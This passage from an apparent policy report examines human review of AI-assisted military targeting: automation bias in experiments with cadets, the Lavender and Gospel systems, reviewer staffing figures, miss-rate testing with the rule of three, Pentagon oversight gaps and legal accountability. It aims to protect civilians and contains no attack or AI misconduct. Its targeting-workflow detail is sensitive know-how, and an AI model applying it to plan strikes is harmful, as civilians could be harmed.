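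Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task does not resemble real targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. Participants also had to rely on memory and never learned whether the robot had been right. A reviewer who can reopen the image has a better way to settle a disagreement, so the software should make the original evidence easy to reach when the model and the reviewer differ.

### Experiments with cadets

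Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public group. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

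The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction between the two. This suggests that reviewers can adjust their trust if they get honest information about a model's testing.

It is less clear that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, the public answered three years before the cadets did, and the cadets volunteered to take part. As students, they also had no experience of reviewing a long list of targets at the end of a night shift.

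Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, about the same share as the public. That figure appears to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the advice agreed. The researchers count advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and the 516 rounds they analyse are roughly all of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often cadets would ignore a correct warning.

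In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The aircraft experiments did not test errors of omission, so neither 8.3% nor 18.2% can be used to estimate how often reviewers would overlook a family the model had missed. Errors of omission matter most when a model has reported no civilians, because the reviewer has no advice to question and may move on.

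Advice can also shift judgements about how much harm is acceptable. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months working in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose one of five options in an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended saving the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

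No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, the result is another reason not to let a model recommend how to weigh civilian lives. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting the competing considerations together, because cadets who heard them one at a time tended to shift towards the most recent one.

### When a person improves on the model

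The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper puts the 370 results on a common scale, where 0 means no difference and 0.5 is usually considered a medium difference.

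People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person to a good model can therefore make the results worse, and a poor model can mislead a good analyst.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

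| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Military reviewers therefore need to be able to do the task without the model. If they can't recognise a school from above, they will have trouble telling when the model has missed one.

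When a model outperforms the reviewers, it is better to divide the work between them than to remove the reviewers. Removing them would have improved the scores in these experiments on average, but the scores mostly measured whether answers were right. Reviewers of a strike also have to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and the harm acceptable, and those decisions stay with people for legal reasons. In nearly all the experiments, the AI and the person each answered the whole question, and the person then chose. Only three experiments gave them separate parts, and the average gain in those was 0.22, which is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

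Most of this research also predates the widespread use of LLMs. The aircraft experiments gave participants a short label, whereas an LLM can give a page of reasons. Küsters and Conradie argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026) that LLMs make automation bias worse because their wrong answers are as fluent and well organised as their right ones. That is plausible, but the experiments with cadets did not test it.

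### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most disputed example of fast human review comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where the military used two software systems called Lavender and Gospel. Lavender marks people as suspected fighters, and Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Neither is a foundation model, but both are relevant because people had to approve the software's proposals, as they do with Maven.

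According to reports that Shoker and Dorsey cite, some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. That is enough time to read a name and look at a photograph, but not to find out whether the person has been confused with a relative. Reviewing the whole list once would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per target, and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes per target.

According to Küsters and Conradie, Dorsey has also estimated that only about 90% of the targets identified were legitimate. If that applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and reviewers would have to catch those errors.

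Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second account, saying in a footnote that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect" and citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They do not examine the dispute further or say how long reviews took.

The Israeli military has replied that its analysts make the final decisions. That answers the charge that software alone chose the targets, but leaves open how much checking each analyst did. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the acceptable level of confidence also needs scrutiny, because whoever sets it decides how many mistaken names will reach the analysts.

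The reported limit of 15 civilian deaths per senior Hamas operative also made it harder to object. An analyst who expected a strike to kill 14 civilians would have had no grounds under that limit to refuse it. According to a Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military used AI to generate new targets after exhausting a list compiled over years, in order to keep up the pace of strikes. More careful review would have slowed this campaign, which may have made it harder for analysts to refuse.

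### How many reviewers a campaign needs

Suppose a force proposes to attack 1,000 sites in a day. If each site takes an average of 30 minutes to review, the reviews will take 500 hours, and the force will need about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If breaks and handovers leave each reviewer 6.5 working hours, it will need 77.

What those people achieve depends on how they review. In the earlier example of screening images, a model reported civilians at 220 of 1,000 sites, and at another 20 it missed civilians who were there. The catch rates below are invented:

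| Review | Reviewer-hours | People | Missed sites remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 220 flagged sites | 110 | 14 | 20 |
| All sites, reviewers defer to the model and catch 20% | 500 | 63 | 16 |
| All sites, reviewers catch 60% | 500 | 63 | 8 |
| All sites twice, each reviewer independently catches 60% | 1,000 | 125 | about 3 |

The deferential and careful teams cost the same, and with either one, a spokesman could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every target. But the deferential team leaves twice as many occupied sites on the list as the careful team.

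Reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings. The model correctly reported civilians at 180 sites. If the careful team dismissed 10% of those warnings, 18 occupied sites would return to the list. Adding the eight that both the model and the team missed gives 26, more than the 20 the model missed by itself. Dismissing a warning should therefore require stronger evidence than accepting one.

Sixty-three reviewers is not many for a military in which more than 100,000 people use Maven. A force can also review planned targets in advance. Seven people could review the 1,000 sites in ten working days, although someone would still have to check for recent changes before the attack. At 30 minutes per target, the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day would require 22 reviewers.

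Finding people with the right skills would be harder than finding 22 people. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops ways to reduce civilian harm, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The centre does not review targets, but for comparison, nine people could examine 144 sites in a shift.

Thirty minutes is also only an average. A radar in empty desert may take five minutes to review, and a building in a crowded town three hours. If every file has the same deadline, reviewers will have too little time for the sites where civilians are most likely to be.

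### Asking reviewers to judge first

Software can hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. This is most useful when the model has found nobody, because a reviewer who sees "none detected" may not search at all.

Judging first does not ensure that people stand by their answer. In experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered before they received advice, and many still changed their answers to follow it. Neither team included a group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether answering first helped.

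Holbrook and colleagues recommend making people deliberate before they see an AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. In targeting, the main benefit may be a record of the reviewer's first judgment. If a reviewer enters "possible school" and changes it to "barracks" after seeing the model's answer, the software can send the file to someone else before the strike goes ahead.

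### Showing sources and doubt

Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people explanations or confidence scores with a model's advice made no significant difference on average. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti on reducing automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

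A source is more useful than an explanation because the reviewer can check it. A reviewer who is told only that "the building appears to be military because of its layout" has to take that judgement on trust, but can dispute it if given a dated image with the relevant wall marked.

Statements of doubt also need to be specific. In US intelligence reports, "likely" can mean a chance as low as 55%, but a commander may take it to mean "almost certainly". A reviewer would learn more from being told that the model missed 30% of occupied houses in tests on similar images, or that nobody has tested it in this region. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that military reviewers would use such information.

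### A second reviewer who looks for civilians

Most people who handle a target file are trying to establish that the target is valid. A commander could assign one person to argue the opposite by looking for signs that a building is a school or a driver is an aid worker. US intelligence standards already require analysts to consider alternative explanations, but an analyst who has spent a week building a case may not look hard for them.

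Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the hours spent on review. The benefit depends on how independently the two reviewers work, as it does with a second model. If both reviewers read the same summary, they may miss the same family. The second reviewer should start from the coordinates and the raw evidence, without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

There is little direct evidence for this arrangement. In Tossell and colleagues' experiment, cadets reconsidered when the adviser spoke up for civilians, which suggests that an opposing view can have an effect. But the cadets may just have followed the most recent advice. A commander could avoid that problem by reading both arguments side by side.

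### Planting errors

The better a model works, the less practice reviewers get at catching its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A force can give reviewers more practice by slipping known errors into the files they receive. An old record of a barracks that has since become a clinic would be a realistic test.

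Planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep looking, and they show the commander what share of them the team catches. Lyell and Coiera's finding makes the idea reasonable but does not show that it works in targeting. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, for example if they always have unusually old dates. Putting false records into a system that directs weapons is also dangerous, so the software must keep planted files out of the approval queue, whatever the reviewer decides.

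### Writing down the reasons

An approval button records who agreed and when, but not what they checked. A written reason can record more if the reviewer has to name the latest evidence of military use and its date, say what would change their mind, and explain any warning they dismissed.

Requiring people to write down why they accepted a recommendation might make them think, but the evidence is thin. Cadets in Tossell and colleagues' experiment had to explain their choices after receiving advice, and about half still moved towards the adviser's first recommendation. People can write reasons for a decision they have already made. Under time pressure, they may also paste the same sentence into every file or ask an LLM to write the reason. A force should bar the model that made the recommendation from drafting the reason for accepting it, and supervisors should read a sample of the reasons.

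Hiding the model's answer and linking every claim to its source are the easiest of these measures to introduce, and both encourage the independent checking that Romeo and Conti found most effective. Second reviews and planted errors take more staff time, so a force might reserve second reviews for buildings in populated areas. None of these measures helps much if the reviewer has only 20 seconds to check a target.

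### Whether faster software leaves more time for checks

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that speed can protect civilians. If software gathers the records and images in a minute, the analyst can spend the rest of a half-hour review thinking about them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports hopes that AI could make vetting faster and more accurate, giving commanders more assurance that they can limit civilian harm. Faster work could also let analysts recheck a site just before an attack, in case people have arrived.

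According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon says its civilian protection centre developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. These reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise.

If the same saving applied to a 30-minute review, each site would take 54 seconds. A commander could use it in several ways:

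- keep 63 reviewers on 1,000 sites, and give them 29 more minutes per site for checks the software can't do;
- keep 1,000 sites and cut the team to two people;
- keep 63 reviewers and approve about 33,000 sites a day.

Only the extra checking clearly helps civilians. Shoker and Dorsey point out that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate, and that nobody outside the Pentagon has verified the figure. They also ask what evidence shows that the tools improve outcomes for civilians.

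Public evidence suggests that militaries have mostly used the savings to cut staff or strike faster. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran war, 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Gaza, AI reportedly helped maintain the pace of strikes. During the Iran war, the head of Central Command said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old intelligence because they were in a hurry.

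Lyngaas notes that the side that completes its decisions fastest has an advantage in battle, so a commander who uses the saved time for checking may lose some of that advantage. A delay can also lead to deaths if a launcher is about to fire. These concerns apply mainly to urgent targets, since a building that has been on the target list for years will usually still be there half an hour later.

Küsters and Conradie say there is no evidence that AI targeting, as militaries now use it, reduces civilian casualties, and that the available evidence points the other way. Public evidence is lacking, but that leaves the software's effect on casualties unknown. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, according to Shoker and Dorsey, and nobody knows how many people would have died in the same campaign without AI. To find out whether saved time helps,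 a force would have to record how long reviewers spend on each site and how many known errors they catch, both before and after it introduces a tool.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that existing oversight cannot keep up with targeting at machine speed, and that allied governments should redesign it and use the same technology to strengthen it. One way to redesign it is to cap strikes at the number that qualified reviewers can check. With 63 reviewers and 30 minutes per site, a commander could approve about 1,000 planned strikes a day, however many the software proposed. To raise that limit, the commander would have to add reviewers or show that the existing ones could catch as many errors in less time.

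## Testing the model together with the people who use it

Before a force relies on a model to find civilians, it needs to know how often its staff will still miss them. It can find out only by testing the staff and the model together, with the data, screens and deadlines they would have in an operation. In the United States, the office that oversees this kind of testing lost most of its posts in 2025.

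### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

According to Shoker and Dorsey, the large AI companies decide whether a model is safe enough to sell without testing it on international law or military decision support. The companies' benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers used to compare models, also leave out stress, rank and time pressure. Shoker and Dorsey want testers to evaluate the model together with its data and screens, the people using it, the command structure and the pace of work. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures may not correlate with performance in operations.

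In this invented example, civilians are present at 100 sites on a target list, and reviewers find none of them without the model's help:

| Stage | Share that passes | Sites remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain some sign of civilians | 80% | 80 |
| The model flags the site | 90% | 72 |
| The reviewer accepts the warning | 85% | 61 |
| The warning reaches the commander in time | 90% | 55 |

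A benchmark measures only the model's 90%. A perfect model would raise the final figure from 55 to 61, while better data, with signs of civilians at 95% of the sites, would raise it to 65. In practice, reviewers also find some civilians themselves, and a model may make them look less carefully. Nobody can tell from the model's score how large that effect is.

### Choosing the test cases

The test needs a claim that it could prove wrong. For example, the claim could be that reviewers who have 30 minutes per site and this version of the model miss civilians at no more than 5% of occupied sites in a given region. "The model helps to protect civilians" is too vague. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that engineers in safety-critical and defence work traditionally judge a system against a "scoped and falsifiable claim".

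Testers then collect sites where somebody has established what the site really is without using the model, for example by visiting. They could use old target records that analysts later corrected, or buildings in their own country or an ally's. Some of the cases should be schools that the file lists as military bases. Testers can create such a case by taking a school in a former barracks and giving reviewers the record from before the soldiers left.

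Testers should rebuild each file using only what had been written by a chosen date. The Minab school would be a poor test for a recent model, which may have learned from news reports that the building was a school. Lesser-known cases are better tests, and testers should keep them secret from the developers.

The set also needs real bases, including some with sports fields and painted walls. Otherwise, a model that called every building a school would get a perfect score. Ambiguous buildings should stay in, although researchers removed them from the published tests of school detectors.

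If half the files in a test describe sites with civilians, reviewers will soon expect them and look harder than they would in a real campaign. If one in five sites on a target list has civilians, a test with the same proportion needs 1,500 files to include 300 sites with civilians.

### Running the test

Reviewers should be tested with the screens, interruptions and deadlines they would have in an operation, and some tests should take place at the end of a night shift. Testers can then repeat the exercise with less time per site. If reviewers miss 8% of occupied sites when they have 30 minutes and 25% when they have five, the commander has a reason to limit the number of strikes so that reviewers have more time for each site.

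Testers give each file to two randomly chosen reviewers, one with the model and one without. The same person should not review a file both ways, because they would remember the building. Testers also score the model alone, since earlier experiments found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two working alone. They record missed sites, false alarms, correct warnings that reviewers dismissed, and the time spent on each file.

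An overall miss rate can hide a dangerous weakness, as in these invented results:

| Type of site | Occupied sites | Missed without the model | Missed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Schools and clinics with correct records | 70 | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
| Schools and clinics listed as military | 30 | 9 (30%) | 15 (50%) |
| Total | 300 | 56 (19%) | 37 (12%) |

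Reviewers with the model miss a third fewer sites overall, but they miss more of the schools and clinics that have wrong records. This may be because the model repeats the label in the record and reviewers take that as confirmation. But the test included only 30 such sites, so the difference between 9 and 15 misses could easily be chance. The force should test more such sites before using the model on old records. It should also break the results down by region.

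### How many sites a test needs

A team that finds the civilians at all 300 occupied sites in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the team has a 1 − *p* chance of finding the civilians at any one site and a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding them at all *n* sites. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of a perfect score at 300 sites is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the team would get one by luck in about one of every 20 tests.

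Statisticians usually set the limit at the miss rate that would give a perfect score 5% of the time:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence.

| Occupied sites tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
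|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% miss rate matters in a large campaign. If civilians had been present at a fifth of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, a team with that rate would have overlooked them at about 26 sites.

Only occupied sites count towards *n*, because a team can't miss civilians at an empty one. A supplier who reports no misses in 1,000 sites, of which 200 were occupied, has shown a miss rate below 1.5%, not 0.3%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of site in the test. If the 300 occupied sites are divided equally among five types of building in two regions, each group has 30 and its limit is about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% for every group would take 3,000 occupied sites.

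The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. Three hundred images of 30 schools are closer to 30 trials than to 300, because whatever hides a school in one image probably hides it in the other nine. Similarly, if the same three people review every file, the result is mostly evidence about those three people.

The rule applies only when the test has no misses. With one miss in 300, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 1.6%, and with three misses to about 2.6%. Comparing two teams takes more cases. If reviewers miss 10% of occupied sites without the model and 5% with it, a test needs roughly 430 occupied sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

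### Repeating the test after a change

A miss rate applies only to the combination of model, instructions, data and working conditions that was tested. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, any earlier results for teams using Claude stopped being good evidence about teams using its successors. A new data feed, a redesigned screen or a shorter deadline can also change the miss rate.

The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) says in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that testing has to continue after fielding, because nobody can test every operating condition in advance, and systems and their uses keep changing.

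Repeating a full test is practical once the cases exist. If each review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,500 files once with the model and once without it takes 1,500 hours, or about two working weeks for 20 reviewers. After a small update, testers could run the model alone on the old cases and call in reviewers if its answers change. Testers also need to add new cases regularly, because reviewers will remember the old ones and developers may adjust the model to do well on them.

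### What auditors found in ten Pentagon projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for AI. For its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

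The department calls its approach "Responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out six tenets on governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, development and purchasing, requirements, cooperation inside and outside the department, and the workforce. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 pieces of work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a formal department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

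Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and the other four had identified none, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The four teams that found no risks are more worrying, because they may not have looked for them. Some projects were still at an early stage, which may explain part of the difference.

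Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Requirements influence what testers measure, so if nobody requires a low miss rate for civilians, a project can pass its tests without anyone measuring that rate.

Seven officials expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know whether there would be any. Without monitoring, a system's miss rate could double without anyone noticing after a change of season or a lost data feed.

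Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog account of the review, mentions some practical obstacles. A Marine Corps response said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where most targeting takes place, and an Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Without that information, testers can still measure how often a team misses civilians, but they can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on their test cases.

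The survey covered a small sample of the 378 AI projects the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warns against generalising from it. Officials described their own projects, and they answered between June and August 2025, before the Iran war. The survey therefore shows that some projects have these gaps, but not how common the gaps are or whether they affected any strike.

The evidence on staffing covers the whole department. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 pieces of work were unfinished in April. A council where parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts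 said collaboration could have helped solve problems they had during that time. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October.

### The independent test office after the 2025 cuts

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out procedures for testing AI during development, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) does the same for operational tests, such as a trial with real reviewers and deadlines. Operational tests are meant to reveal when a system meets its technical specifications but is still of little use in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the campaign group POGO.

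The armed services run most operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over faulty weapons. The office's independence matters because the people who buy a system have an interest in a good result.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and end its contractor support. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He estimated savings of $300 million a year. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*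 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Staffing has since recovered slightly. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, although it gives only 89 for May 2025, not 126. The posts are divided among air, naval, land, space and cyber work, with no separate group for AI. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but that is still almost four per post, and some of the posts are administrative.

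Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the data. The cuts also reduced their secure workspace, making it harder to oversee classified programmes.

Coverage is thinnest for systems the Pentagon buys quickly. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff fear that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO reports this concern but does not say that any service has done so.

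Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers say that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

The Pentagon still has an independent test office, DOT&E, but it has little capacity to test AI models frequently as they change. Anyone who hears that a targeting tool has passed its tests should ask whether the tool is on DOT&E's oversight list, who ran the tests, and whether real reviewers took part.

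### Fielding quickly and learning in use

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he counts test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the department is removing. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a law imposes it. Since the Responsible AI tenets come from a memo rather than a law, the board could presumably waive them.

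There is a serious case for testing quickly. Developers release new models every few months, so a test that takes a year produces results for a model that staff may no longer use. Some problems appear only in the field. Waiting also leaves civilians at risk, because the existing process misses many of them, and a tool that could have found some of them can't help while it is still being tested.

Staff can learn from use only if they find out when the tool was wrong. A programmer usually discovers quickly that a model's code does not run, but if a model misses a family in a basement and the building collapses, the staff who relied on it may never know. The Pentagon made no site visits when it counted the civilians its strikes had killed in 2025, so it would have had trouble finding such errors. Learning from such errors also means civilians die before anyone corrects the tool.

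Testing need not take a year. In a December 2025 report, GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and collect users' opinions throughout, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO concluded that the same practices could help the Pentagon field weapons faster. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

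The risk of early use also depends on what staff do with the output. A force could field a model early if the model only adds warnings, reviewers still do every existing check, and someone watches for false alarms and for reviewers who start to look less carefully. If staff can shorten a review when the model finds nothing, the force should complete the full test before fielding it. Until then, the force can run the model on real files without showing reviewers its answers. This would reveal crashes, missing data and cases where the model's answers differ from the staff's, but not civilians that both had missed.

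## Establishing who answers for the decision

Even a well-tested team will miss civilians at some sites, and somebody has to answer for the strikes that follow. The law holds people and states responsible, never software. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) makes this point but warns that responsibility is harder to establish when bad data, a wrong output and a careless reviewer all contribute to one mistake. Criminal courts mostly judge people on what they knew or intended, and each person involved in such a mistake may have known very little.

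### From the analyst to the state

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That covers the staff who prepare a strike as well as the commander who approves it.

An analyst who knowingly enters a false record could be guilty of a crime, but most bad records come from carelessness, which militaries usually treat as a disciplinary matter. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a court-martial can convict people for neglecting a duty they knew or should have known they had, but the duty has to exist first. If nobody had told analysts how to report that a building looked like a school, the analyst who mentioned the Minab school to one colleague in 2019 may not have neglected any duty.

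In practice, the penalties have been mild. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz but charged none of them with a crime, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Military lawyers advise the commanders who make the decisions, so a lawyer answers mainly for the quality of the advice. A lawyer who knows that a building is a school and helps to conceal that fact could be an accomplice. One who saw only a summary that left out the doubts has less to answer for, unless the summary gave them reason to ask for the sources.

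A commander who approves a strike answers directly for that decision. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for crimes by their subordinates. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies this doctrine to superiors who knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was breaking the law, and who did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish the violation.

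Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If a model labels a school as a barracks and the staff honestly believe the label, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander then answers only for their own choices, including letting staff rely on the tool with little checking.

Courts also disagree about how much a person must have known to be guilty. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike also relied on recklessness. A commander who ignored an obvious risk could therefore be guilty under the recklessness standard but not under the Rome Statute.

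A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court convicts anyone. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay Iran $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of the Iranians killed. A state can still argue that it took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a violation.

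Some of the people responsible never see the target, including the official who approved the software after weak tests, the developer who chose the model, and the commander who set the deadline. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A reviewer who had 20 seconds to approve a target is in that position. Investigators who looked only at the person who gave the approval would miss the people who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

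### When relying on a faulty tool is an excuse

The classic case on mistaken information is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were following his retreat. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because he could honestly have reached his conclusion from what he knew at the time.

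Since the 1977 protocol added the duty to verify targets, an honest mistake about a target has been a weak defence if a simple check would have corrected it.

Suppose a model finds no civilians in a building, but a family was in the basement. The commander has a good defence if testers had tried the tool in that region and in similar light, reviewers had done the usual checks, and nothing suggested that anyone was there. Commanders can't test a model themselves, any more than they can test a missile's guidance system, so they have to rely on the people who did.

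The defence is much weaker in these cases:

- The commander knew, or the test report stated, that the tool did not work in the conditions of the strike, such as darkness.
- Somebody raised a doubt, or the software showed a warning, and the commander went ahead without resolving it.
- The missing information was easy to find, for example on a public map.
- The commander had created the shortage of time by approving more planned strikes than the staff could check.

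This is why it matters which account of Minab is right. CNN's sources said commanders set aside alerts about old intelligence, in which case they had been warned about the data. If nobody alerted them, the first question is why the staff who maintained the records did not warn them.

A known error rate creates a harder problem. In the earlier example, a model cleared 780 sites, and 20 of them had civilians present. A commander who attacked all 780 could say that each site had a 97% chance of having no civilians, but some of the attacks would almost certainly hit sites with civilians present. The law mostly judges attacks one at a time, which favours the commander. But whoever decided that the model's clearance was enough to attack chose a policy with a predictable number of mistakes, and should have to explain why no further check was feasible.

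### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, an official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic testing. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

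Officials have defended the flexibility of "appropriate" by arguing that a gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs different supervision from a bomber over a city. A critic of a Senate bill that uses similar wording told Responsible Statecraft that leaving the word undefined creates a "loophole". The flexibility also makes a strike harder to check, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a target and one who spends 30 minutes could both be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgment.

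Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive because it covers weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a person has selected. The second definition mentions functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator, but as part of a weapon. Maven is separate software. Staff use it to choose coordinates for a missile, which would fly to any coordinates they gave it.

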